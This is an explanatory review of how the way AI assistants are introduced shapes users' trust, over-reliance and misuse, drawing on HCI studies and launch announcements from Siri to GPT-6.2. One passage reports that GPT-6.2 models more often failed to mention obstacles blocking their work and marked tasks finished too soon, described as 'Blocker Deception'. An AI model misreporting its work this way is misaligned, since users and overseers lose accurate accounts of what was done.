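# How the way AI assistants are introduced affects lasting trust and misuse

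## What are launch framing, trust calibration and misuse?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa, are programs that answer questions, write text and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. Few users can inspect how these programs work or know how often they make mistakes, so people tend to learn about an assistant first from the words its maker uses to present it. Launch framing means those words: the name, the comparison ("a personal assistant", "a friend"), the claims, and the text people read when they first open the program. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study whether such words change what people believe about an assistant, how far they say they trust it, and what they do with its answers, any of which can change without the others.

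Microsoft built the chatbots Xiaoice and Tay on the same underlying technology, but marketed Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear" and described Tay as an AI with "no chill". Xiaoice gathered millions of monthly users, while Tay drew so much trolling that Microsoft withdrew it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) suspect that the descriptions contributed to these outcomes, but concede that they can't fully explain them. The two bots also had different users in different countries, and either difference could have mattered as much as the description.

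### What counts as framing

An assistant's manner of speaking is separate from its launch framing. For example, an assistant with a modest welcome screen may still answer everything in a tone of complete certainty. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list citations, assertive phrasing and a confident tone among the features of language models that can lead people to overrate them. The evidence on a warm manner is less clear. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots, and another in which people put more trust in an extroverted AI financial adviser although its guidance was objectively worse. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that fluent, responsive conversation produces much of the trust in chatbots, whether or not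 the chatbot has proved reliable. If they are right, the introduction may have little influence compared with the conversation that follows, and a study that changes both at once can't separate their effects.

Quality is a separate concept, meaning how often an assistant's answers are right on a given task. A maker can make quality part of the framing by including a test score in the launch announcement, though Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that 85% on a technical benchmark means much to an everyday user.

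Later press coverage falls outside launch framing because the maker does not write it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) lists media coverage and cultural narratives among the influences that people bring to a chatbot before they first use it. Such hearsay can change behaviour. False alarms usually make people slower to respond to a warning system, but *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an experiment in which gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the slowing. Researchers who study the framing of a famous assistant are therefore adding a description to whatever participants have already heard.

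### Warmth and competence

Most launch framings fall into four groups. Oracle-like framing presents an assistant as an expert or an authoritative source of answers. Playful framing presents it as fun, cheeky, childlike or experimental, and companion framing as a caring social partner. The fourth and plainest framing presents it as a tool.

Social psychology offers a way to compare them. According to *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, 2007), people who meet a stranger judge warmth, or whether the stranger means well, and competence, or whether the stranger can act on those intentions. A high score on one often goes with a low score on the other. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) linked the warm but incompetent combination to pity and the competent but cold one to envy. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*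 (2024) points out that makers' claims about AI divide the same way, with some about whether the system does the job and others about whether it has good intentions towards the user.

Khadpe and colleagues asked online workers to rate possible descriptions of a chatbot for competence and warmth, from 1 to 5, with 50 ratings for each description. A "trained professional travel assistant" scored 4.05 for competence and 3.62 for warmth, while a "shrewd travel executive" scored 3.40 and 2.22. Oracle-like framing therefore rates high on competence, but its warmth depends on the kind of expert the maker chooses. The closest comparisons to playful framing were two young characters, who were expected to be less competent and were not consistently seen as warm. "Toddler" scored 1.54 for competence and 3.36 for warmth, and "inexperienced teenager" scored 2.25 and 2.65.

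The best source on companions and tools is *From tools to thieves*, a survey by Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025). Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...", then used a language model to score the answers for warmth and competence. Comparisons to a friend scored high on warmth and middling on competence. Comparisons to a search engine scored higher on competence and lower on warmth, and comparisons to a tool also scored relatively low on warmth.

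These positions are approximate. In the survey, answers that likened AI to a child scored above zero for competence because people wrote about how a child learns and grows, whereas "toddler" ranked last for competence in the ratings by Khadpe and colleagues. The two studies used different scales, but the mismatch also shows that makers don't control which aspect of a comparison people focus on.

*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) tested whether a description alone can change behaviour. Each of 400 US residents had ten tokens and could send any number of them to another player, who would receive triple the amount and decide how much to return. Some participants read that the player was human, others that it was an AI agent. The text also described the player as either a "partner" who wanted the best for the participant or an "opponent"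 acting for its own good, and rated its skill 1/10 or 10/10. On average, people sent 6.32 tokens to the well-meaning AI and 3.47 to the selfish one. Skill mattered less, with averages of 5.56 and 4.89 tokens for the two skill levels across human and AI players.

In this game, a few words changed how much real money players sent, though each token was worth only a penny. But players can infer something about the other side's interests from the word "opponent", and it is prudent to send less to an opponent. A cheerful name on a welcome screen is a very different kind of framing. The game also had no wrong answers for people to accept or reject.

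### Mental models, folk theories and anthropomorphism

A mental model is a person's picture of what a system can do and how it will behave. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine expects it to look things up, while someone who thinks of it as a friend may expect it to take their side. When people can't see how a system works, they form folk theories, which are informal explanations of why it acts as it does. Khadpe and colleagues give the example of YouTube users who think of the site's recommendation algorithm as a "drug dealer".

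Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Fabes and colleagues summarise a theory by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, who expect people to do this when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to understand or predict the thing, and when they lack human company. A human name or job title can create the first condition before anyone uses the assistant. It may affect how well-intentioned the assistant seems more than how capable it seems. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, the more human-like of the 20 groups of comparisons tended to be warmer (a correlation of 0.45), but the researchers found no significant link between human-likeness and competence.

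### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, two engineers then at the University of Iowa, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using what the system produces. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on, or finds that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A person may also use a system they distrust because nothing else is available.

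Lee and See also say that people base their trust on a system's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). Purpose tends to count only if someone has told them what the designer intended. Launch framing provides this information, along with claims about performance, before people have seen the system work.

A second source of trust is the category that a person or system belongs to. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. An assistant given an expert's title gains some of this trust without having passed a licensing exam. Lee and See warn that such trust can collapse when the category turns out to be wrong.

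Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a system and how reliable it is on the task. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also describe specificity, which is how closely trust follows the strengths and weaknesses of particular functions. For example, a chatbot can be good at summarising a contract and bad at finding precedents. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that an AI had invented. Those lawyers may have judged the chatbot's general ability fairly well but still trusted it with the wrong task.

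Reported trust correlates with reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gives correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 between users' reported trust and their acceptance of wrong advice, and of −0.74 to −0.90 between trust and their rejection of right advice. The paper groups exchanges by the trust level the user last reported and calculates the correlations across those groups, which smooths out differences between people. A single person's rating probably predicts that person's behaviour less well.

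*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, since someone can express high trust in a system that merely agrees with them. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but largely use the same behavioural measures for both, such as how often people follow the AI's predictions.

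### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for bad reliance comes from a 1997 paper on automation by Parasuraman and Riley. They define use as an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, commonly caused by frequent false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance.

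An inflated introduction comes closest to abuse, since the fault starts with the maker, but it does not quite fit any of Parasuraman and Riley's four categories. They used "abuse" for the choice of which jobs to automate, not for advertising. They say that abuse can promote misuse and disuse among operators, and an inflated introduction could plausibly do the same.

In everyday use, "misuse" also means using a system to do harm or treating it abusively. The trolls who went after Tay misused it in this sense without relying on it. A cheeky introduction might reduce over-reliance by making people more sceptical of a chatbot's facts, but increase harmful use by making them more inclined to bait it. The claims about misuse below are therefore worded to show whether they concern over-reliance or harmful use.

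### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| All answers | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, which here is 15 of 20, or 75%. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, which here is 4 of 80, or 5%. The user accepts 91% of all answers.

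The last figure combines the other two, weighted by how often the chatbot is right: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.91. The other two can't be worked out from it, because users can reach 91% in different ways. One user could accept all 80 right answers and 11 of the 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance of 55%. Another could accept 71 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance of 100%.

An acceptance rate that equals the chatbot's accuracy doesn't prove that trust is well calibrated either, because it doesn't show whether the person can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 80 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right. A person who accepts 80 may have picked out the right ones, or may have accepted four in every five without reading them, including on average 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

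The 75% may include wrong beliefs the user already held. If the user held five of the 15 before asking, the chatbot misled them only ten times. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a two-step design, in which people give their own answer, see the AI's, and then decide whether to change theirs. Some researchers leave out every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, but 13 of the 22 studies report over-reliance using the simpler count, which includes those cases.

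Counting accepted errors also assumes that each answer is clearly right or wrong and that the user accepts or rejects all of it. Ibrahim and colleagues object that people rarely use chatbots this way. Users ask follow-up questions, keep one paragraph and drop another, or adopt a line of thought without its details. The count therefore works well for factual questions but poorly for advice about a career or a marriage.

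### Two predictions about a flattering introduction

Suppose the maker of this chatbot introduces it as an expert. Psychologists have two theories of how that label affects users' judgment, and Khadpe and colleagues trace both to work by Sherif and others in 1958. According to the first, assimilation, people judge an experience as closer to what they expected than it was. Users who expect an expert would therefore think better of the chatbot than they would have without the label. In support, Khadpe and colleagues cite a study in which people rated the same interactive system higher after reading a positive review of it and lower after reading a negative one.

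Contrast means that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. On this theory, the 20 wrong answers do more damage to an "expert" than to a "beginner", so the flattering introduction backfires. Interviews with users of voice assistants fit this theory. Jokes hidden in the software raised users' hopes of what else it could do, and they reported disappointment when they reached its limits. The theories can be compatible. When Khadpe and colleagues changed only the comparison used to describe a travel-planning chatbot, they found contrast for competence and assimilation for warmth.

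Contrast can only occur if people notice that the system falls short of their expectations. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that language models state invented facts in the same fluent, confident prose as true ones. A user who can't tell which 20 answers are wrong won't be disappointed by them, so on such tasks we would mainly see assimilation. Both theories also concern how people evaluate a system, which may not match how they use it. A person might rate the "expert" poorly for its tone or speed and still accept its errors.

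### What a full demonstration would need

A study would have to assign launch framing at random to show that it causes lasting over-reliance. People normally choose their own assistants, and those who pick a companion are likely to differ from those who pick a tool. Fabes and colleagues cite evidence that loneliness is associated with both anthropomorphism and trust in chatbots, so in a survey of existing users, the effect of loneliness could easily look like an effect of the word "companion".

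The system would have to behave identically in every group. Researchers can fix the answers in advance or, as Khadpe and colleagues did, have trained people play the chatbot without knowing which description each participant has read. Letting a real chatbot respond freely is riskier, because people who expect it to be like a toddler may write to it differently and get different replies.

The study would then have to count both the wrong answers people accept and the right answers they reject. If it counted only the wrong answers accepted, an introduction that frightened people into rejecting everything would look like a complete success.

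Finally, researchers would have to repeat the count days, weeks or months later. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure reliance exchange by exchange and that its development over time remains under-explored. Assistants that remember their users make this harder. Fabes and colleagues point out that such a chatbot adapts to the person, so it is a meaningfully different system by the 500th interaction than it was at the tenth. Two groups given different introductions might talk to it differently from the first day and, after a few months, no longer be using the same assistant. Researchers could switch the memory off, but they would then be studying a product that few people use in that form. If they leave it on, part of any lasting effect may come from how each group has shaped its own assistant.

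## How have AI assistants been introduced to the public?

Developers choose how they introduce AI assistants to sell a product or recruit testers, whereas laboratory experiments can assign introductions at random. Developers also revise their introductions as the product changes. Between 2011 and 2026, they moved from offering help with errands to offering expert work, though not steadily.

### Voice assistants

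Apple introduced Siri in October 2011 as one feature of a new phone. In its press release, Apple (2011) called Siri "an intelligent assistant" that "understands context". Most of the examples were everyday tasks, such as giving a weather forecast when someone asks if they will need an umbrella, or setting a reminder to call Mom without the user having to look up her number. But Apple also made a much broader promise, that people could "get answers, find facts and even perform complex calculations". The only hint that Siri might fall short was the word "beta", in the paragraph on prices and availability. The release contains no jokes, so Siri's humour, which was in its replies, is part of the assistant's behaviour rather than its launch framing.

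Amazon's Echo speaker, with the assistant Alexa built in, followed in November 2014. iClarified's *Amazon Announces 'Amazon Echo' Speaker With Built-In Personal Assistant* (2014) reproduces the launch text. In it, Amazon described the speaker as "designed around your voice" and told customers to "just ask for information, music, news, weather, and more". "Alexa" is the word that wakes the speaker in that text. By the British launch in September 2016, Amazon was calling Alexa "she" and promising customers they would "get answers instantly". It also described Alexa as "always getting smarter", which implies room for improvement but doesn't mention wrong answers.

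### ChatGPT and its first rivals

Meta and OpenAI both released text generators in November 2022. Meta presented Galactica as a language model for science that could summarise papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. It also warned people on the demonstration site, in capital letters, never to follow a language model's advice without verifying it. Scientists got Galactica to write fluent articles full of invented facts, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

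Two weeks after Galactica appeared, OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT as a "research preview" and asked the public to help find its weaknesses, offering up to $500 in credits through a feedback contest. The first limitation OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI said this was hard to fix because the stage of training that rewarded good answers had no source of truth to check them against, and because a model trained to be more cautious declined questions it could answer correctly. OpenAI also admitted that rewording a question could change the answer. An image in *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article on the launch, shows that the opening screen put limitations next to capabilities.

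The sample conversations made ChatGPT look better than the list of limitations did. OpenAI conceded that its models usually guess what a user means when they should ask, but in the first sample, ChatGPT asks for more context about a user's faulty code. In another, a user mentions Columbus coming to the US in 2015. ChatGPT points out that Columbus died in 1506, while an older model, InstructGPT, answers as if the premise were true. A reader who saw only the conversations would have pictured an assistant that asks when it is unsure and corrects false premises.

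Microsoft and Google responded in February 2023. Microsoft called its new Bing, a search engine with a built-in chatbot, a "copilot for the web", implying that the user stays in control. The interface included a note that "surprises and mistakes are possible". Google called Bard an "experimental conversational AI service". When it opened Bard to the public in March, it warned that replies could be inaccurate or offensive. Google's own advertising had already shown Bard wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system.

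The most openly playful launch was xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023). Elon Musk's AI company said it had modelled its chatbot on the *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and promised "a bit of wit", "a rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions" that most other systems reject. xAI also framed Grok as oracle-like, intending it to "answer almost anything". The Guide in Douglas Adams's novels is hugely popular but often wrong, so their readers could take the comparison as favourable or unfavourable.

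xAI did state some serious limits. It called Grok a "very early beta product" with two months of training behind it, and ETCentric's *Elon Musk's xAI Rolling Out 'Grok' LLM in Early Access Beta* (2023) quotes its admission that Grok "can still generate false or contradictory information". But xAI also told people not to use Grok "if you hate humor", and that was the warning with which Fortune (2023) opened its report.

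### From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it focused largely on the model's voice. The company promised "much more natural human-computer interaction", demonstrated the model laughing and singing, and said that it had only begun to explore the model's limitations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the single word "her", the title of a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his voice assistant.

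When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it promised "expert-level intelligence" for everyone and said that using the model should feel like chatting with "a helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence". The word "friend" suggests warmth more than competence, and "PhD-level" adds the claim of expertise. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT does not replace a medical professional.

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap". Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. On the launch page, OpenAI called Astra its best-aligned model, meaning the one whose behaviour best fits what people intend, and told users they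 could delegate tasks with more confidence in its judgement. In a separate pitch to businesses, the company promised first results "closer to something a team can put to use".

The last two claims differ from most of the earlier ones. Apple described what Siri could do, whereas OpenAI gave customers a reason to hand over more work and, by implication, to check less of it. OpenAI offered evidence, including a new test of whether the model oversteps its bounds when a task is difficult or impossible.

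OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reads more like a tool catalogue. Under the heading "A new standard for professional work", it recommends Astra for a customer's "hardest projects" and Sol as the "go-to model for everyday work". OpenAI still presents the models as experts. It promises professional outputs that "match industry standards", and Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, reports that the company is promoting GPT-6.2 Astra to scientists as the world's best model for them, with a score 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's on a benchmark of scientific work.

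In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed a fault that matters a great deal for how far users can rely on its new models. In two tests, the models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a separate safety document, covers the problem under the blunter title "Blocker Deception".

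| Launch | Name or comparison | Competence claimed | Warmth or humour | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, 2011 | "Intelligent assistant" | Understands context, finds facts | Natural speech | "Beta" |
| Alexa, 2014 | Speaker "designed around your voice" | Information on request | A human name; "she" by 2016 | None in the main description |
| Galactica, 2022 | Language model for science | Summarises papers, solves maths problems | None prominent | Never follow advice unverified |
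| ChatGPT, 2022 | "Research preview" | Answers follow-ups, admits mistakes | Conversational manner | "Plausible-sounding but incorrect" answers |
| Bing chat, 2023 | "Copilot for the web" | Better search, fuller answers | Conversational manner | "Surprises and mistakes" |
| Bard, 2023 | A poet's title; "experimental" | Draws on the web to answer | Creativity, curiosity | Inaccurate or offensive replies |
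| Grok, 2023 | *Hitchhiker's Guide* | Answers "almost anything" | Wit, "rebellious streak" | "Very early beta"; false information |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | "her" | Live speech, images and text | Laughter, singing | Limitations largely unexplored |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Friend with a doctorate | "Expert-level intelligence" | "Helpful friend" | No replacement for a medical professional |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | "AGI era" | "Generational leap", better judgement | None prominent | Users to decide whether it is AGI |
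| GPT-6.2, 2026 | "New standard for professional work" | Outputs that "match industry standards" | None prominent | May not mention obstacles |

### Advertising, interface warnings and terms of use

Microsoft's terms of use for Copilot, the successor to Bing chat, give users mixed messages. The terms, which took effect in October 2025, begin with "Welcome to Copilot, your personal AI companion!" (Microsoft, 2025). Further down, Microsoft warns that responses can seem convincing and still be wrong, and tells people to check them before they make decisions or act. Under "Important disclosures & warnings", it says that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that people shouldn't rely on it for important advice. Microsoft also says that users are "solely responsible" for the results of any task they ask Copilot to carry out for them.

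The clause went viral in 2026, and Microsoft confirmed that it needed updating, as ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reports. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'*, the company called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's days as a search companion in Bing. That only partly explains the clause, because Microsoft had not sold Bing chat as entertainment either. The clause also stayed in the October 2025 terms, which Microsoft said in its summary of changes it had "rewritten and reorganized" to be clearer and simpler.

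Briefly also contrasts the clause with praise for Microsoft 365 Copilot from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. That comparison is less damning than it looks, because these terms don't apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot unless otherwise stated in the product. Still, the two products share a name, and a customer who has heard that "Copilot" is good at office work may not know which one they have opened. In November 2026 Microsoft's website described Copilot as "AI built to help you get things done", almost exactly how Apple had described Siri.

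OpenAI advertised GPT-5 as an expert. It also told users in a line beneath the chat box that ChatGPT "can make mistakes", and in its terms of use not to treat the output as their sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice.

Some of these statements are compatible. A model can be the best in the world for scientists and still be wrong fairly often, since "best" only compares it with its rivals. But the advertising and the terms conflict over what the user should do. People consult an expert largely to avoid working out the answer themselves, while the terms leave them to check anything important. Someone who followed the terms strictly would lose much of the advertised time savings.

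Makers can reasonably argue that lawyers write terms of use to limit liability and that few customers read them as a description of the product. If that is true, makers can't also cite the terms as proof that they told users about the limits. The warning beneath the chat box is easier to see, but it is the same whether someone asks for the capital of France or the dose of a drug. It can lower a person's trust in general, but it doesn't indicate which answers to check.

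### Why the launches are not an experiment

Like Tay and Xiaoice, Galactica and ChatGPT differed in more than how they were introduced. Meta presented Galactica as knowledgeable about science and withdrew the demonstration within days. OpenAI asked for help finding ChatGPT's faults, and ChatGPT was a huge success. Both companies gave a warning, so that can't explain the difference. The tone of the introductions might, but so might the products or their first users. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on conversations written by people and on their rankings of its replies. Galactica's first users included many scientists, who were unusually well placed to notice invented science.

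Comparisons across years are even harder. A person who tried GPT-5 in 2025 may have had nearly three years' practice with chatbots, while almost nobody who tried Siri in 2011 had any. Makers also tend to claim more when they have a better system to sell. If people rely more on GPT-6.2 than they did on Siri, they may be responding to bolder claims or may have noticed that it is right more often.

Early testers of an AI assistant may review a different version from the one the public receives. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops, confusing responses and tasks that the models marked as finished too soon, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI believes that some of these reviewers missed last-minute improvements. If so, their reviews warned customers about faults in a version that was never released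 to them.

Announcements can also change after they are published. OpenAI has since added a note at the top of its 2022 post saying that ChatGPT "has evolved substantially", so readers today get a slightly different introduction than the original readers did. Many early users probably never saw the post. People hear about assistants from friends, teachers and colleagues, or find one already installed on a new phone.

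Journalists add their own comparisons. On the day Amazon announced the Echo, Lorenzetti (2014), in *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa*, likened it to Apple's assistant, as did the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Echo is Siri for the entire house* (2014). Newcomb (2014), in *How Amazon Echo Can Hear What You're Saying From Across the Room*, compared it with Samantha, the assistant in the film *Her*, and found that it lacked her "lustiness or personality". Some of the first customers may therefore have expected something like Siri, or even Samantha, although Amazon had described a speaker that would play music and report the weather.

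## Where do people's theories of feeds, voice assistants and chatbots come from?

People who never read a launch announcement still form an idea of how an assistant works. Researchers first studied where people get such ideas about social media feeds, in which an algorithm chooses the posts a person sees, and later turned to voice assistants and chatbots. Most used interviews and surveys. These methods work well for finding out what people believe and where they think they learned it, but they can't show what people would have believed if the maker had described the system differently.

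### Social media feeds

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, about the News Feed, the stream of posts on the site's home page. They asked each person whether a post would appear in their feed if a friend shared it with all her friends. Twenty-five believed it would. They didn't know that Facebook's algorithm left posts out, although all but one of the participants used the site every day.

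The researchers then used a program called FeedVis to show each participant two columns, one with every post their friends had written over a period of up to a week, and one with only the posts Facebook had shown them. Some participants had believed that their feed was complete, so when a friend's posts were missing, they had looked to the friend for the explanation. Seven had assumed that the friends didn't post, a few thought that a friend had left Facebook, and others had concluded that a friend didn't feel close enough to share things with them.

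Only three of the 15 participants who already knew about the filter had learned of it from other people or the news. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that Facebook must leave something out because there was too much to show. Eslami and colleagues found no link between awareness and years on Facebook, number of friends or the share of posts hidden, though with 40 people they could easily have missed a modest one. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook gave them statistics on how many people each post reached, evidence that other users lacked.

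Two to six months later, the researchers emailed everyone and received 30 replies. Twenty-one people said they had started trying to steer what they saw, for example by changing their settings or being choosier about what they "liked". One had quit Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Most of the 30 were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. There was no comparison group, and the email suggested examples of changes people might have made, so 21 may be too high. Bucher (2016), who studied tweets and interviews with 25 Facebook users, argues that people's ideas about the algorithm also help shape it. Someone who "likes" fewer posts because of a theory, for example, gives Facebook different data.

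In a second paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 users and identified ten folk theories of how the filter worked. Quartz lists all ten in *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. Some people thought they saw more of the friends they interacted with most, and others thought plain text reached more people than photos. A few regarded Facebook as all-seeing and impossible to understand. When asked how they would change their feeds, participants used only two of the theories, the one about interacting with friends and the one about the site's settings. Eight people could think of no way to change anything.

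A folk theory can be useful without being right. Quartz describes a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people understand thermostats. Some people thought a thermostat works like a tap, so turning it further makes the heat flow faster. This is less accurate than thinking of it as a switch, but in some cases the people who believed it used less energy. Users have little reason to replace a theory that gives them good results, and that could also be true of someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine and mostly asks it easy questions.

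French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, developed a way to study such ideas by asking people for metaphors instead of technical explanations. In the first of three studies, 3,375 people supplied metaphors for the News Feed or Twitter. In the second, with 1,547 people, the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that tend to go together, to combine the metaphors into a few underlying theories. They repeated the analysis with another 1,597 people and found four main theories, which they called the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box. People held all four about both sites. People who use the same product evidently don't all compare it to the same thing, so other influences, including the maker's words, may also shape their theories.

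### A theory of something nobody had used

In February 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would stop showing posts in chronological order and let an algorithm rank them by relevance. Users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. For *Algorithms ruin everything*, DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), who call the report false, collected 102,827 English-language tweets posted in response to it over about five days. They and their assistants classified 10,050 tweets by hand and trained software to classify the rest. Of the hand-classified tweets, 68% were negative and only 77 were positive.

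Fewer than a quarter of these tweets contained any theory of what the algorithm would do. Most of the theories were vague predictions that an algorithm would change the timeline or end its chronological order. A minority included a mechanism, such as favouring popular accounts or showing what Twitter wanted people to see. Some users expected Twitter to become like Facebook. People with more specific theories tended to make more specific complaints, for instance that the change would ruin live commentary on sport.

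The hashtag attracted people who were angry, so the 68% doesn't represent Twitter users in general. But the case shows that a description alone can produce expectations, and strong feelings, about a system that nobody has tried. The description came from a journalist, and readers compared it with a service they already knew well. People who meet a new kind of assistant have no earlier version to defend or judge it by, so they may react less strongly, or may accept the maker's comparison more readily.

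### Where feed users get their information

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, asked 28 people aged 19 to 25 how they thought Facebook, Twitter or Instagram determined who would see their posts. The interviewer put each factor a participant had mentioned on a card, asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the feed worked, and then asked how they knew.

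Most participants (89%) based their theories on what they saw on the platform, such as patterns in their feeds or what happened to their own posts. Some treated the controls as clues. One reasoned that the content of a post must matter because Facebook offered a button for seeing less content of a certain kind. Half of the participants combined this evidence with outside information, usually from friends, partners or the press. One had suspected since high school that "likes" affected the feed, but became sure only when her boyfriend, who had read about it on Reddit, told her so.

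People who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills, while those who favoured outside information were all below average. If this holds for assistants, the people who depend most on what others tell them are also the least able to check it, and a maker's introduction could influence them more. However, given the 89% figure, at most three people can have relied on outside information alone, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

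The researchers also tested how firmly people held their theories by giving them extra cards with factors from earlier research, such as location or time of posting, and asking them to revise their arrangements. They judged 60.7% of the theories malleable and 28.6% rigid, and couldn't classify the rest. One participant tripled the number of factors in her arrangement. Another rejected every new card and said he trusted his own observations. Those with rigid theories had mostly worked them out from the platform, with little help from other people.

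The interviewers described the new factors only as ones that people often mention and never said that they were true, so this does not show that users who have learned from experience ignore corrections. Rejecting a rumour in favour of one's own experience can be sensible. A firm, well-supported correction from Facebook might have persuaded more of these users.

The study has two gaps that limit what it can show about launch framing. DeVito and colleagues had no brand-new users in their sample, which matters because cognitive science research they cite suggests that people can correct a wrong first theory only within a limited time. They also grouped help manuals with friends and magazine articles as outside information, and they don't report how many participants got their ideas from the companies that make the feeds. At least one had learned partly from Facebook's own manuals.

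### Voice assistants

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, found that users of voice assistants often had little idea how much their assistants could do. Between November 2014 and February 2015, they interviewed 14 people, mostly British, who considered themselves regular users. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now and one used Microsoft's Cortana, with two people using both Siri and Google Now. Half of the 14 said outright that they did not know what their assistant could do.

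Thirteen of the 14 users had started by playing with the assistant, partly to find out what it understood. They asked for jokes and looked for "Easter eggs", humorous replies that its makers had written for particular phrases. But a scripted joke is a poor guide to the rest of the software, because it works whenever someone says the right phrase. One woman found that Siri "nailed the jokes" but could hardly make out her words when she wanted something done. Luger and Sellen think the humour led people to expect a social intelligence that the assistants lacked.

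When an assistant failed at an important task, most users gave it between two and six chances. Sarah, a magazine editor, said "I gave it the benefit of the doubt" before deciding that Siri was "always going to be rubbish". After that, users relied on the assistant only for simple jobs such as weather forecasts, reminders and alarms. Most would not let it place a call for fear of ringing the wrong person, and everyone wanted to check complicated tasks on the screen.

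We can't tell whether this was under-reliance, because Luger and Sellen did not measure how often the assistants were right. Refusing to let Siri dial may have been good judgement. But there was probably a downside later, because less technical users tended to conclude from failures that the assistant couldn't learn. They then tried fewer new things with it and could easily miss an improvement.

Users' beliefs about an assistant did not always match how they used it. They cut their requests down to a few keywords and stopped asking for anything difficult, but still credited the assistant with wit or moods. Sarah was certain that Siri had once answered her sarcasm with sarcasm. A researcher who only counted her requests would have thought she saw Siri as a crude tool, and one who only asked about its personality might have overestimated how much she used it.

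People with less technical knowledge started with higher expectations and were more likely to call the assistant "he" or "she". They were also more likely to blame themselves when it failed, saying they had used the wrong words, much as the Facebook users blamed their friends. This self-blame complicates the theory of contrast, according to which people think worse of a product when it falls short of its introduction. If users think a failure was their own fault, they may give up on the task without thinking much worse of the product.

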